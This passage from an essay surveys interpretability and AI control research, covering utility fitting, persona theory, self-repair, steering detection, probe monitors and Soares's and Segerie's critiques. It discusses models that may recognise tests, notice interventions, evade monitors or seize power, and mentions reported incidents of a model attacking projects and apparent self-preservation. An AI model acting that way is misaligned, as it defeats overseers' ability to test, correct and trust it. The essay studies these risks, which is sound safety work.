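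But Soares leaves open the possibility that someone could untangle the mess. He worries that untangling it would make AI systems more capable before it made them controllable, because a tangled system is also inefficient. The Sokoban research is a small example of this pattern. Once the researchers understood the agent's planning circuit, they made the agent solve larger levels by adjusting a few weights, but they never gave it a different goal. Separately, Soares argues that a theory of AI minds would have to work the first time it really mattered.

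Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are more pessimistic about finding mechanisms but more optimistic about control. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which many weak connections together produce behaviour that no single part explains. They think explaining a model by following its neurons is as misguided as forecasting the weather by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph were enough, someone could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, where they think many of the risks lie.

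The comparison of a terabyte with a paragraph has the same problem as the argument about balloons, since describing one of a model's drives doesn't require summarising everything it knows in a paragraph. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. Even so, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working with patterns of activity across many neurons, which they say has already made models more honest and more resistant to attack without any account of the underlying mechanism. In effect, they accept much of the claim about irreducibility but reject the claim that control requires reduction.

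### Habits that depend on the situation

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, describes how messy drives might form. When an action leads to reward, training strengthens the computations that produced the action, making them more likely to influence behaviour in similar situations. Over time the system accumulates many such influences, or shards. A child might have one shard that activates at the sight of juice and another that activates around friends. Behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strong each one is. The maze-solving mouse, with its separate attractions to the cheese and the corner, fits this description fairly well.

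Drives of this kind can still reduce to a compact rule. The weighted rule for flattery, for example, is also a set of influences that depend on the situation. Twenty shards with stable weights would have a short description. They would lack one only if their effects interacted in so many ways that the weight of each circumstance changed with all the others. Dependence on context makes a drive harder to discover from a few tests, though.

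In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope argues that values form through a fairly simple process, again using ice cream as the example. Evolution gave people circuits that treat sugar, fat and salt as rewarding. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. Without the reward, the preference would not develop. Pope concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, but concedes that this is not easy, partly because they often train a reward model whose exact behaviour they don't know.

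Pope's view is closer to Lillicrap and Kording's than it first appears. Pope attributes powerful thinking to "simple learning processes applied to complex data", and Lillicrap and Kording also locate the simplicity in the learning rule and the complexity in the data. They say that knowing how a network was trained is far more useful for changing it than having its weights. On both accounts, a developer might understand how a drive forms without being able to summarise the drive. Kutasov and colleagues relied on that kind of understanding when they traced Claude's misbehaviour to a gap in its safety training.

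Pope also cites a study in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million weights. This doesn't contradict the figure of 100,000, because the two measure different things. Each of the 40 numbers sets how far to move along a particular direction in the space of weights, and the researchers obtained those directions from earlier training of the same kind of network. Describing the classifier from scratch would also require specifying the directions, each of which has nearly 30 million coordinates. The result therefore doesn't provide a short description of what any of the models learned, but it does show that training runs are more alike than one might expect, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to carry findings from one model to another.

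### A network that found a rule

At least one kind of network contains a compact principle. For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

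At first, the network memorised the training questions and got the others wrong. After much longer training, it began to answer nearly all the questions correctly, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained network and found that it used roughly the following procedure.

1. The network converts each number into positions on several circles. For a and b, it computes cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb), where ω = 2πk/113 and k is a different whole number for each circle.
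2. It combines these to get the position of the sum, using identities such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. It scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(ω(a + b − c)) over the circles, and gives the answer with the highest score.

When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With only one circle, a wrong answer can come very close to that. If k = 1, an answer that is off by one has a cosine of about 0.998. But an answer that nearly matches on one circle has a much lower cosine on others, and the network that the researchers studied most closely used five circles. A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

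The network had roughly 200,000 weights, none with an obvious meaning, but it was mostly carrying out a procedure that fits in a few lines. Anyone who hadn't thought to describe it with circles would have seen a mess. Training had also moved the network from something like a lookup table to something like a rule, apparently because the researchers penalised large weights and the rule worked with smaller ones.

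Still, modular addition is more like noughts and crosses than Go, because it has a compact solution for the network to find. The study shows that training can find a short principle where one exists, but it does not show that flattery or ambition has one. The procedure the network learned is also a skill rather than a drive, and understanding it reveals nothing about what a system would use it for.

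### Do language models have a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a compact summary of what language models prefer. They took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers then tried to fit the choices with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model values it. Their version gives outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

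P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 50% and 1 into about 84%.

This formula uses 1,000 numbers to describe preferences across all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes. It can work only if those preferences are fairly consistent. It would not fit a model that preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10 and $10 to a kayak. In the largest models, such cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, and the fit improved as models became more capable. Probes could also predict the utilities from a model's activations, and for larger models these predictions were almost as accurate as the fitted numbers.

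Some patterns were even more compact and took only two numbers to describe. The utility of N units of one good, such as lives saved in a given country, was usually close to a·ln(N) + b. Mazeika and colleagues compared these curves and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. They concluded that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that developers should reshape those systems directly.

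The disturbing exchange rates may partly reflect the use of forced-choice questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale. The model may have no real preference, so that small biases determine its answer when it has to pick. Or training may have taught it to give the acceptable answer whenever one is available. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. Results from the two scales alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

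*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives a more telling test of whether the preferences affect anything besides answers to questions about them. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the earlier procedure on seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won a competition. Some of these outcomes were ones the model ranked highly, and others were ones it ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing what was at stake.

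| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, against no stated cause | 40.5% |

An appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they were able to do better. They also took some notice of the prize, because they did worse when it was harmful. But they worked no harder for outcomes they ranked high than for those they ranked low. The test has limits, since a model might not believe in the sponsor, or might do routine work to the same standard whatever is at stake. Even so, on this evidence the fitted utilities are an efficient summary of how models answer a certain type of question, rather than a description of a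 drive, which should influence behaviour in many situations.

Watching what models do may produce a better summary than asking them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results, and the preferences inferred from these choices described their actions substantially better than the preferences they stated. These summaries apply to particular tasks, so a developer might need many of them. Models' judgements about value can also be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a given person would pay for various things and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers, though these answers concerned that person's preferences, not the models' own.

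*Utility Engineering* also includes an experiment in control. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the answers a simulated assembly of American citizens gave to preference questions, without locating or editing any internal utilities. The model's agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If the utilities don't motivate the model in other tasks, changing them may not change what it does there.

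### A character as a summary

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes another compact description, a general account based on the personas that appeared in research on emergent misalignment. On this account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict text by and about them. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and the system's behaviour follows largely from that character's traits. A developer would therefore predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would give that answer in that situation.

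This principle would be very useful if true, because a short description of a person implies a great deal. Someone who hears that a new colleague is conscientious but easily offended can predict behaviour in many situations. The description works because the listener already knows a lot about people, and the model has learned much of the same from text. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that researchers might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. For assistants built on language models, ordinary talk about character may be a rough version of such a language.

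The theory explains the results on insecure code and some odd behaviour that developers had no reason to reward. When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model went on to name that goal as making paperclips. This is a standard example in stories about dangerous AI, so the model was probably drawing on a familiar type of character. Marks and colleagues infer that dangerous behaviour in such systems will usually come from traits that people recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and that researchers can look for these traits in the activations.

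*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotions as accurately from models trained only to predict text as from finished assistants. This suggests that later training reuses existing representations of emotion. But the earlier objection about static word vectors applies here too, so the result is weak evidence for a simulated character.

A more serious problem is that the theory is hard to refute. Models sometimes make mistakes that no human character would make, such as treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the system simulating the character, just as an author's ignorance might appear in a character's speech. This explanation is reasonable, but the theory rules out very little if every unfamiliar behaviour can count as a failure of simulation. They also warn that representations a model learned from human text may be easier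 to interpret than ones it developed later, which would make the evidence look more favourable to the theory than it is.

Even researchers who explain a system's behaviour by the Assistant's character are unsure how much of it the character explains. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would have the goal of keeping the user talking, but the whole system would behave as if it did, so a developer who understood every character perfectly would still miss this drive.

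One experiment hints that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide the model's next task. Heads meant a simple probability question, and tails meant writing code to poison a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The coin was the user's, so a neutral simulator should have predicted about even odds. A similar bias appeared in many variants of the experiment, but not in the version of the model before its later training.

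Marks and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning, if run for much longer, could create drives with no basis in any human character, as it does in game-playing networks that start from random weights. The persona model is therefore a promising partial principle for current chatbots, and it could become less accurate as training methods change.

### When errors have no pattern

All these proposals assume that a model's behaviour is consistent enough to summarise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent its errors are. They divided each model's errors into two parts,

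error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the error in the model's average answer and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Suppose that the right answer is 10. A model that says 12 every time has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is right, so all of the error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

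They usually ran each model at least 30 times on every question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks covered science and general knowledge, software repair, and safety. On every task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among answers to the same question, those that followed unusually long reasoning were less consistent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions needing more thought.

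The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the transformers got larger, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

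Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, some failures have no drive behind them for researchers to find. Anyone investigating the attacks by Mythos 5 should take that possibility seriously.

But incoherent behaviour can still have a simple description. A model that picks each answer by rolling a die is completely incoherent, yet one line describes it. Consistent behaviour can also lack a short description, as when a model follows a fixed table of a million unrelated entries. The study shows that behaviour on hard tasks contains a lot of randomness. This limits how well anyone can predict a single run, however well they understand the model, but it leaves open whether the average behaviour follows a simple rule.

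The study also provides little evidence about hidden goals. The researchers chose tasks with a known right answer, because bias is undefined without one, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were reasonably well specified. They worry that where an objective is badly specified, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. Averaging can also reduce randomness. When the researchers averaged the answer probabilities from several attempts by o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. A model acting in the world often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

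### Predicting without a principle

A drive may be predictable even if it has no short description. The simplest way to predict what a network will do is to run it. Developers can copy a model exactly, put the copy in a situation and see what it does, which nobody can do with a person. This requires no governing principle, but developers must reproduce the situation well enough that the copy reacts as the model would in reality.

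People can also predict the overall behaviour of a system that they can't describe in detail. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without knowing the paths of its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording warn against expecting the same for brains, because gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and retain effects of an animal's whole life. They accept that a rough summary might help with particular predictions, but think it could not do what the brain does in complicated environments. That is a much higher standard than control requires, since a developer who wants to know whether flattery will increase only needs a summary that predicts flattery.

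*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a regularity of this rough kind. The researchers fine-tuned models to show an unsafe or a flattering persona in one subject, then measured how often it appeared in others. When they trained the whole model, the two rates often followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) = a + b·Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the function used for the utilities. If a were −1 and b were 0.5, for example, a persona that appeared 50% of the time in the trained subject would appear about 16% of the time in the new one, and a rise to 84% would bring that to about 31%. For flattery, the rates in the two subjects were nearly equal across four pairs of subjects. The unsafe persona generalised more steeply when the researchers trained only the earlier layers of the model than when they trained only deeper ones.

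A developer could use such a line to estimate how far an unwanted trait will spread without knowing how the model represents it. But someone first has to measure the line by running tests in both subjects, and the line can't be used to predict spread to kinds of situations that nobody thought to include.

### Hunger without a theory

Biologists have had to control drives without complete theories of them. Researchers can switch on hunger, for example, even though it depends on fat stores, blood sugar, hormones, the time of day, the smell of food, habit, mood and company, and nobody can write a formula that predicts what a person will eat.

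In *AGRP Neurons Are Sufficient to Orchestrate Feeding Behavior Rapidly and Without Training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) modified a group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, so that light would make them fire. When they turned on the light, well-fed mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, and stimulating as few as 800 of the neurons was enough. The mice ate more when more neurons responded or the light flashed faster. They needed no training, and the light did not make them start drinking.

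In the terms used for AI models, the researchers had localised a cause of eating and could use it to steer behaviour. They did not have to describe how the mouse finds food, chews it or chooses between two pellets, because the rest of the brain handled those steps. This is strong evidence that control does not always require a full account of a drive. Even a drive with very complicated effects can have a simple place to intervene.

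Drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after meals, show that people can also turn hunger down, to great benefit. Companies first developed these drugs for diabetes. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (Wilding et al., 2021) reports a trial of 1,961 adults in which those taking semaglutide lost on average 14.9% of their weight over 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those on a placebo. Researchers knew a good deal about the hormone, but they had no general theory of appetite and still don't.

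The drug also has weaknesses like those of steering. It often causes nausea, and people respond to it differently. In a follow-up of the same trial, participants regained about two thirds of the lost weight in the year after they stopped taking it. The drug suppressed the drive while people took it but did not replace that drive with a different one. No one could have used it to install a precise preference either, such as a desire to eat exactly the amount of vegetables a doctor recommends.

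The comparison has limits. Animals have needed to eat for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has given every healthy mouse the same specialised cells, which researchers can identify by a gene the cells express. Training doesn't guarantee that a chatbot's drive for approval has its own neurons, or that the next version will have the same ones. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a mouse doesn't recognise an experiment and hide its hunger. And doctors can count a drug as a success if it helps most patients and harms few, but a developer worried about a catastrophe needs control that holds in rare cases too.

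In other respects, networks are easier to control than animals, since researchers can set any activation and undo any change.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the researchers could check whether the methods led to the right explanation. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

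One method was to remove the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to small parts of a brain. Removing certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but left the other two games working. Each of these transistors contributes to some basic operation, such as adding two binary digits, that *Donkey Kong* happened to need at that point and the other games did not. A neuroscientist who got the equivalent result in an animal might wrongly conclude that the damaged parts were specific to one behavior. The researchers also looked for correlations between transistors and the brightness of the screen, and for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. They found plenty of structure, but nothing that would have explained how the chip processes information.

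The removal experiment did provide a sort of control. Someone who wanted to stop *Donkey Kong* and keep the other two games could remove one of those transistors, and the chip would pass every available test. But it would presumably fail on other programs that need the same operation. Many edits to language models carry the same risk. A component that seems responsible for flattery in three kinds of conversation may do something more general, and disabling it could damage abilities that nobody thought to test.

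Engineers who know the chip's design have much better control. They can write a new program and predict what it will do without considering individual transistors, because the design organises these into larger units such as registers and an adder. The methods of neuroscience missed these organising principles, so the failure of current interpretability tools to find compact principles in a language model would be poor evidence that there are none.

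This comparison only partly supports the optimists. People designed the chip to be understood and programmed, with clean boundaries between its parts. Nobody did that for a trained network, where many features share the same neurons and later layers can compensate for damage to earlier ones. However, Jonas and Kording studied the chip running just three games, while researchers can test a language model on millions of prompts and watch its features form during training. They may therefore learn more about a network than neuroscience's methods revealed about the chip, but they have no design document to check their explanations against.

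## Would the control hold in a new situation or a more capable system?

A trained network has no design document, so researchers judge an explanation of it by how well it fits what the network does. A different explanation might fit just as well, and an intervention based on the first could then pass every available test but fail where the two predict different behavior. This problem has appeared even in tiny networks. Control can also fail because a model compensates for a disabled part or detects that someone has altered its activations.

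### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had learned XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B),
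- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

Both formulas are correct for all four possible inputs, but they suggest different edits. The first suggests finding the part of the network that computes "A AND B" and holding it at 0, which would make the network answer 1 when both inputs are 1. The second has no "A AND B" step, and holding its "A AND NOT B" step at 0 would make the network answer 0 when only A is 1.

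The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers tried deleting parts of it and found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then labelled the units in each circuit with logical operations that matched their activations. Each circuit allowed an average of 535.8 sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

For the second search, the researchers began with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that behaved like the steps of either one. They counted a match only if changing those units altered the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. This test is stricter and closely related to activation patching, but 159 matches passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm. An explanation can therefore correctly predict the results of interventions without being the only one that does.

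As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many things. But the problem persisted in a much larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

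Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The reply works well for XOR, which has only four inputs to check, but is weaker for a language model, because nobody can check every input. Suppose a chatbot's frankness could be explained either by an aim to be accurate or by an aim to give answers its raters would accept. The two explanations predict the same answers whenever raters can spot mistakes, but different answers on questions too hard for the raters, and a more capable model will face more of those questions.

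### Compensating for a missing part

Self-repair is a more direct threat to edits that remove something. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a model recalling a fact, another attention layer had a larger effect than before. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found a general tendency across model families and sizes, and across the full range of training text. When they disabled individual attention heads, later components often compensated for part of the lost effect.

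When an attention head is disabled, rescaling can make up for part of the loss. A transformer rescales its running total to a standard size before producing its output. Suppose the total measures 6 along the direction for the right answer and 8 at right angles to it. Its size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the measurement for the right answer becomes 6/10 = 0.6 after rescaling. Disabling a head that supplies 3 of the 6 reduces the size to √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.54, and the rescaled measurement becomes 3/8.54 ≈ 0.35. Had the size stayed at 10, the result would have been 0.3, so rescaling restores about a sixth of the loss.

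In the other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda identified, "anti-erasure", small groups of neurons that normally suppress the answer promoted by earlier layers suppress it less when the head is missing. It is unclear why models repair themselves, since nobody disables their parts in ordinary use. One hypothesis is that each layer refines a running prediction, so later layers correct errors whatever their cause.

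If a developer disables the main source of flattery in a model, other components could restore some of it through self-repair. Testing the edited model would reveal this, because the compensation happens whenever the model runs. But Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of self-repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. The edit could then reduce flattery in the conversations the developer tested but barely change it, or even increase it, in others. Rushing and Nanda measured the effects of single attention heads on the model's predictions, so nobody knows how strongly a model would restore a whole drive.

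Self-repair also makes diagnosis harder. A component may produce most of a behavior even if disabling it changes little, because another component can take over. *The Hydra Effect* therefore warns against ranking components by how much the output changes when researchers remove them.

### When a model notices the intervention

A capable model might also respond to the fact that someone is interfering with it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude could detect changes to its own activations. He told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. In some trials he added a steering vector he had computed for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in others he added nothing.

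The models sometimes reported an injected thought and named the right concept before the vector had visibly influenced their writing, so they couldn't have worked it out by reading their own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and some other models succeeded less often. Tests of this kind require more than a "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, doesn't count an answer that names an unrelated concept.

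Models may detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model normally denied any injection, but its activations contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It also got better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected, with its answers carrying 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61. Its identification was still far from reliable, since perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

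This could undermine the use of steering to make tests more realistic, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If a model notices that someone is suppressing its suspicion of a test, it has a new reason to suspect that it is being tested. These experiments provide no evidence that a model changed its behaviour for this reason, and the researchers had prompted the models to look for interference. Still, developers can't assume that a model is unaware of steering just because the model doesn't mention it, and future models may be better at detecting it.

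### The test that nobody can run

Technical improvements might reduce all three problems, but some situations would remain untestable. Carlsmith argued that developers can't safely give a system a real chance to seize power in order to see whether it declines. They can run a great many other tests, so the question is what those would establish.

If a model fails with probability p in a certain kind of situation, it passes n independent tests of that kind with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, so a million tests without a failure would support a failure rate below about three in a million. But this limit applies only if the situations that matter resemble the tests. A real chance to seize power differs from every test at least in that the model could succeed. A model that has power as a goal and can detect this difference would pass all the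 tests and then try to seize power when it had a real chance.

Developers could try to learn what a model would do with a real opportunity by giving it a convincing fake one. If the model believes the opportunity is real, its choice is good evidence of what it would do. It is hard to know whether the model believes this, especially since a more capable model is likely to be harder to fool. Interpretability could help by revealing whether the model suspects a test.

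In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues that this only moves the problem. He compares it to a country that tests Bob, a candidate for dictator, by making him mock dictator of a town and watching whether he abuses his power. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so the trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. With a good enough theory of Bob's mind, observers could predict what he would think if the army were really his, and perhaps induce that state of mind in a simulation. But they would still be relying on the theory to judge whether the simulated state matched the real one. The theory would first be truly tested when Bob took command, and if it was wrong, they could not try again.

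Soares's other comparison is with Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for two centuries but fails at very high speeds. Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by less than one part in a billion at the speed of a satellite in low orbit, but at 90% of the speed of light the true momentum is about 2.3 times what the formula gives. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Similarly, a theory of a model's drives might fit every laboratory result but fail once the model has options it never had in the laboratory.

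Soares agrees that the comparison also suggests a way to reduce the danger. Newton's theory is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, so developers should give an advanced system the least ambitious task that meets their needs. Good theories also tend to earn trust by making surprising predictions. Soares wants researchers to show their understanding by predicting strange failures and by writing programs that do some of what only trained systems can now do. The Sokoban researchers made a small prediction of this kind when they worked out from the circuit that their agent would sometimes prefer a longer route, and then confirmed it.

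One commenter on the post objected that control often comes after capability. According to the commenter, the Wright brothers first built gliders that flew well, then solved steering fairly quickly. This is a reasonable argument for studying capable systems rather than waiting for a theory. But the brothers could build another glider after a crash, while Soares's argument concerns a case that allows no second attempt.

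A stronger objection is that real opportunities to misbehave vary in scale. Mythos 5 attacked real people's projects in July 2026, and developers could study the attacks and try to prevent more. Such incidents narrow the gap between mock power and real power but don't close it, because a model might behave well while people can still stop it and differently once they can't.

### One layer among several

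Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer expects interpretability to guarantee safety, but he still thinks it can help. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had once hoped researchers might understand everything important inside a model, but this had not worked out well. To rule out deception, researchers would have to understand so much of a model that the part they didn't understand was too small to contain any, and Nanda no longer considers this realistic.

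Nanda doesn't think any other method can provide such a guarantee either, and compares the demand to asking for proof that a particular person will never betray anyone. He used to think interpretability had a small chance of mattering enormously, and now thinks it has a high chance of mattering moderately. He wants several imperfect methods that each add some confidence. Interpretability could help researchers check whether a model recognises a test, monitor models in use, and investigate incidents.

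Nanda's main example is the use of probes to monitor models. His team tested whether probes could detect harmful requests when the user had added a jailbreak, a trick for getting past the model's refusals. One reported detection rate was 99.9%, but Nanda warns that this sounds more impressive than it is, because detecting harmful intent in the user is much easier than detecting it in the model. The probes worked because the jailbreaks broke only the link between the model's recognition of harm and its refusal, leaving the recognition intact. Probes are also cheap enough to run on every conversation. However, attackers had not yet had much chance to beat them.

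How much extra safeguards help depends on whether they miss the same dangerous actions. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same actions. A model that deliberately evaded its overseers would tend to make the failures coincide, for example by behaving well whenever it recognised a test. Probes are useful here because they examine the model's internal activations rather than its behaviour, though a model may learn to evade them too.

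### The case against interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie was more sceptical in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), which reviewed Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI. He argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. If DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, he wrote, it would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting. Researchers also tended to explain phenomena only after someone else had found them. For example, they noticed grokking by watching a network's performance and studied the mechanism afterwards.

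Segerie gives several arguments against listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. Danger comes from how features work together, much as a molecule's properties depend on how its atoms are combined. A model might also carry out a harmful plan that isn't stored in its network, for instance by looking up a recipe and following it.

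Segerie also quotes an argument by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, yet still take the chance when it comes. An inspection before release would then find no such plan, however good the tools were.

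Later work has answered some of this by showing that interpretability sometimes reveals a problem before behaviour does. For example, OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature reacted to smaller amounts of bad training data than ordinary tests did. In the auditing experiments with planted motives, access to activations helped investigators explain odd behaviour when conversation alone had not. A monitor that runs while the model works can also look for a plan when the opportunity to act on it arises, so it doesn't have to find one in advance. That partly answers Hubinger's argument, provided that the model represents its intention in a recognisable form and the monitor acts in time.

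On other points, the record supports Segerie. People discovered the July 2026 attacks from the models' behavior, and DeepMind resolved the case of Gemini's apparent self-preservation by reading its reasoning and changing the prompt. Training data has also changed a frontier model's dispositions more than any edit to its internals has.

Segerie did find one application promising: locating a system's goal and redirecting it. He liked that it would not require reverse-engineering the whole model, and he cited the maze-solving mouse as an example. But he doubted that steering vectors improved much on prompting or could work reliably against deception. Later comparisons of steering with prompting largely support his first doubt.

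### Could AI systems do the interpreting?

Large models have too many parts for people to examine by hand. Chris Olah, a founder of interpretability research, has suggested that the field may eventually need to rely on AI automation. With such automation, a more capable model would still be harder to understand, but researchers could also use more capable models to study it.

The evidence so far is mixed. AI auditors that could read a model's neurons identified most planted habits, but auditors looking for a hidden motive behind many habits usually failed, even with natural language autoencoders. Claude was only modestly better than chance at predicting which of several similar features would affect an answer.

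Automation also creates a problem of trust. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, the component that describes a model's activations starts as a copy of that model. If the model had a motive to hide something, the copy might have the same motive. Nothing in their results suggests this has happened, and they checked their main findings with independent methods. But such checks would be harder if the component understood much more than the people supervising it.

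Developers might instead have a trusted older model examine each new one. Nanda thinks that if they get the early stages right, they may be able to build confidence from one generation to the next, though he is unsure. Errors could accumulate. If each model had a 95% chance of judging the next correctly, and one mistake was enough to break the chain, a chain of ten judgements would have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of holding. Checks from outside the chain, including ordinary tests of behaviour, would improve those odds.

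Soares and Segerie worry that AI systems able to explain other AI systems could also improve them. Segerie argues that a system that could rewrite GPT-4 as readable code would already be dangerously capable. Soares expects AI assistants to speed up the development of more powerful systems long before they make those systems controllable.

### Where things stood in late 2026

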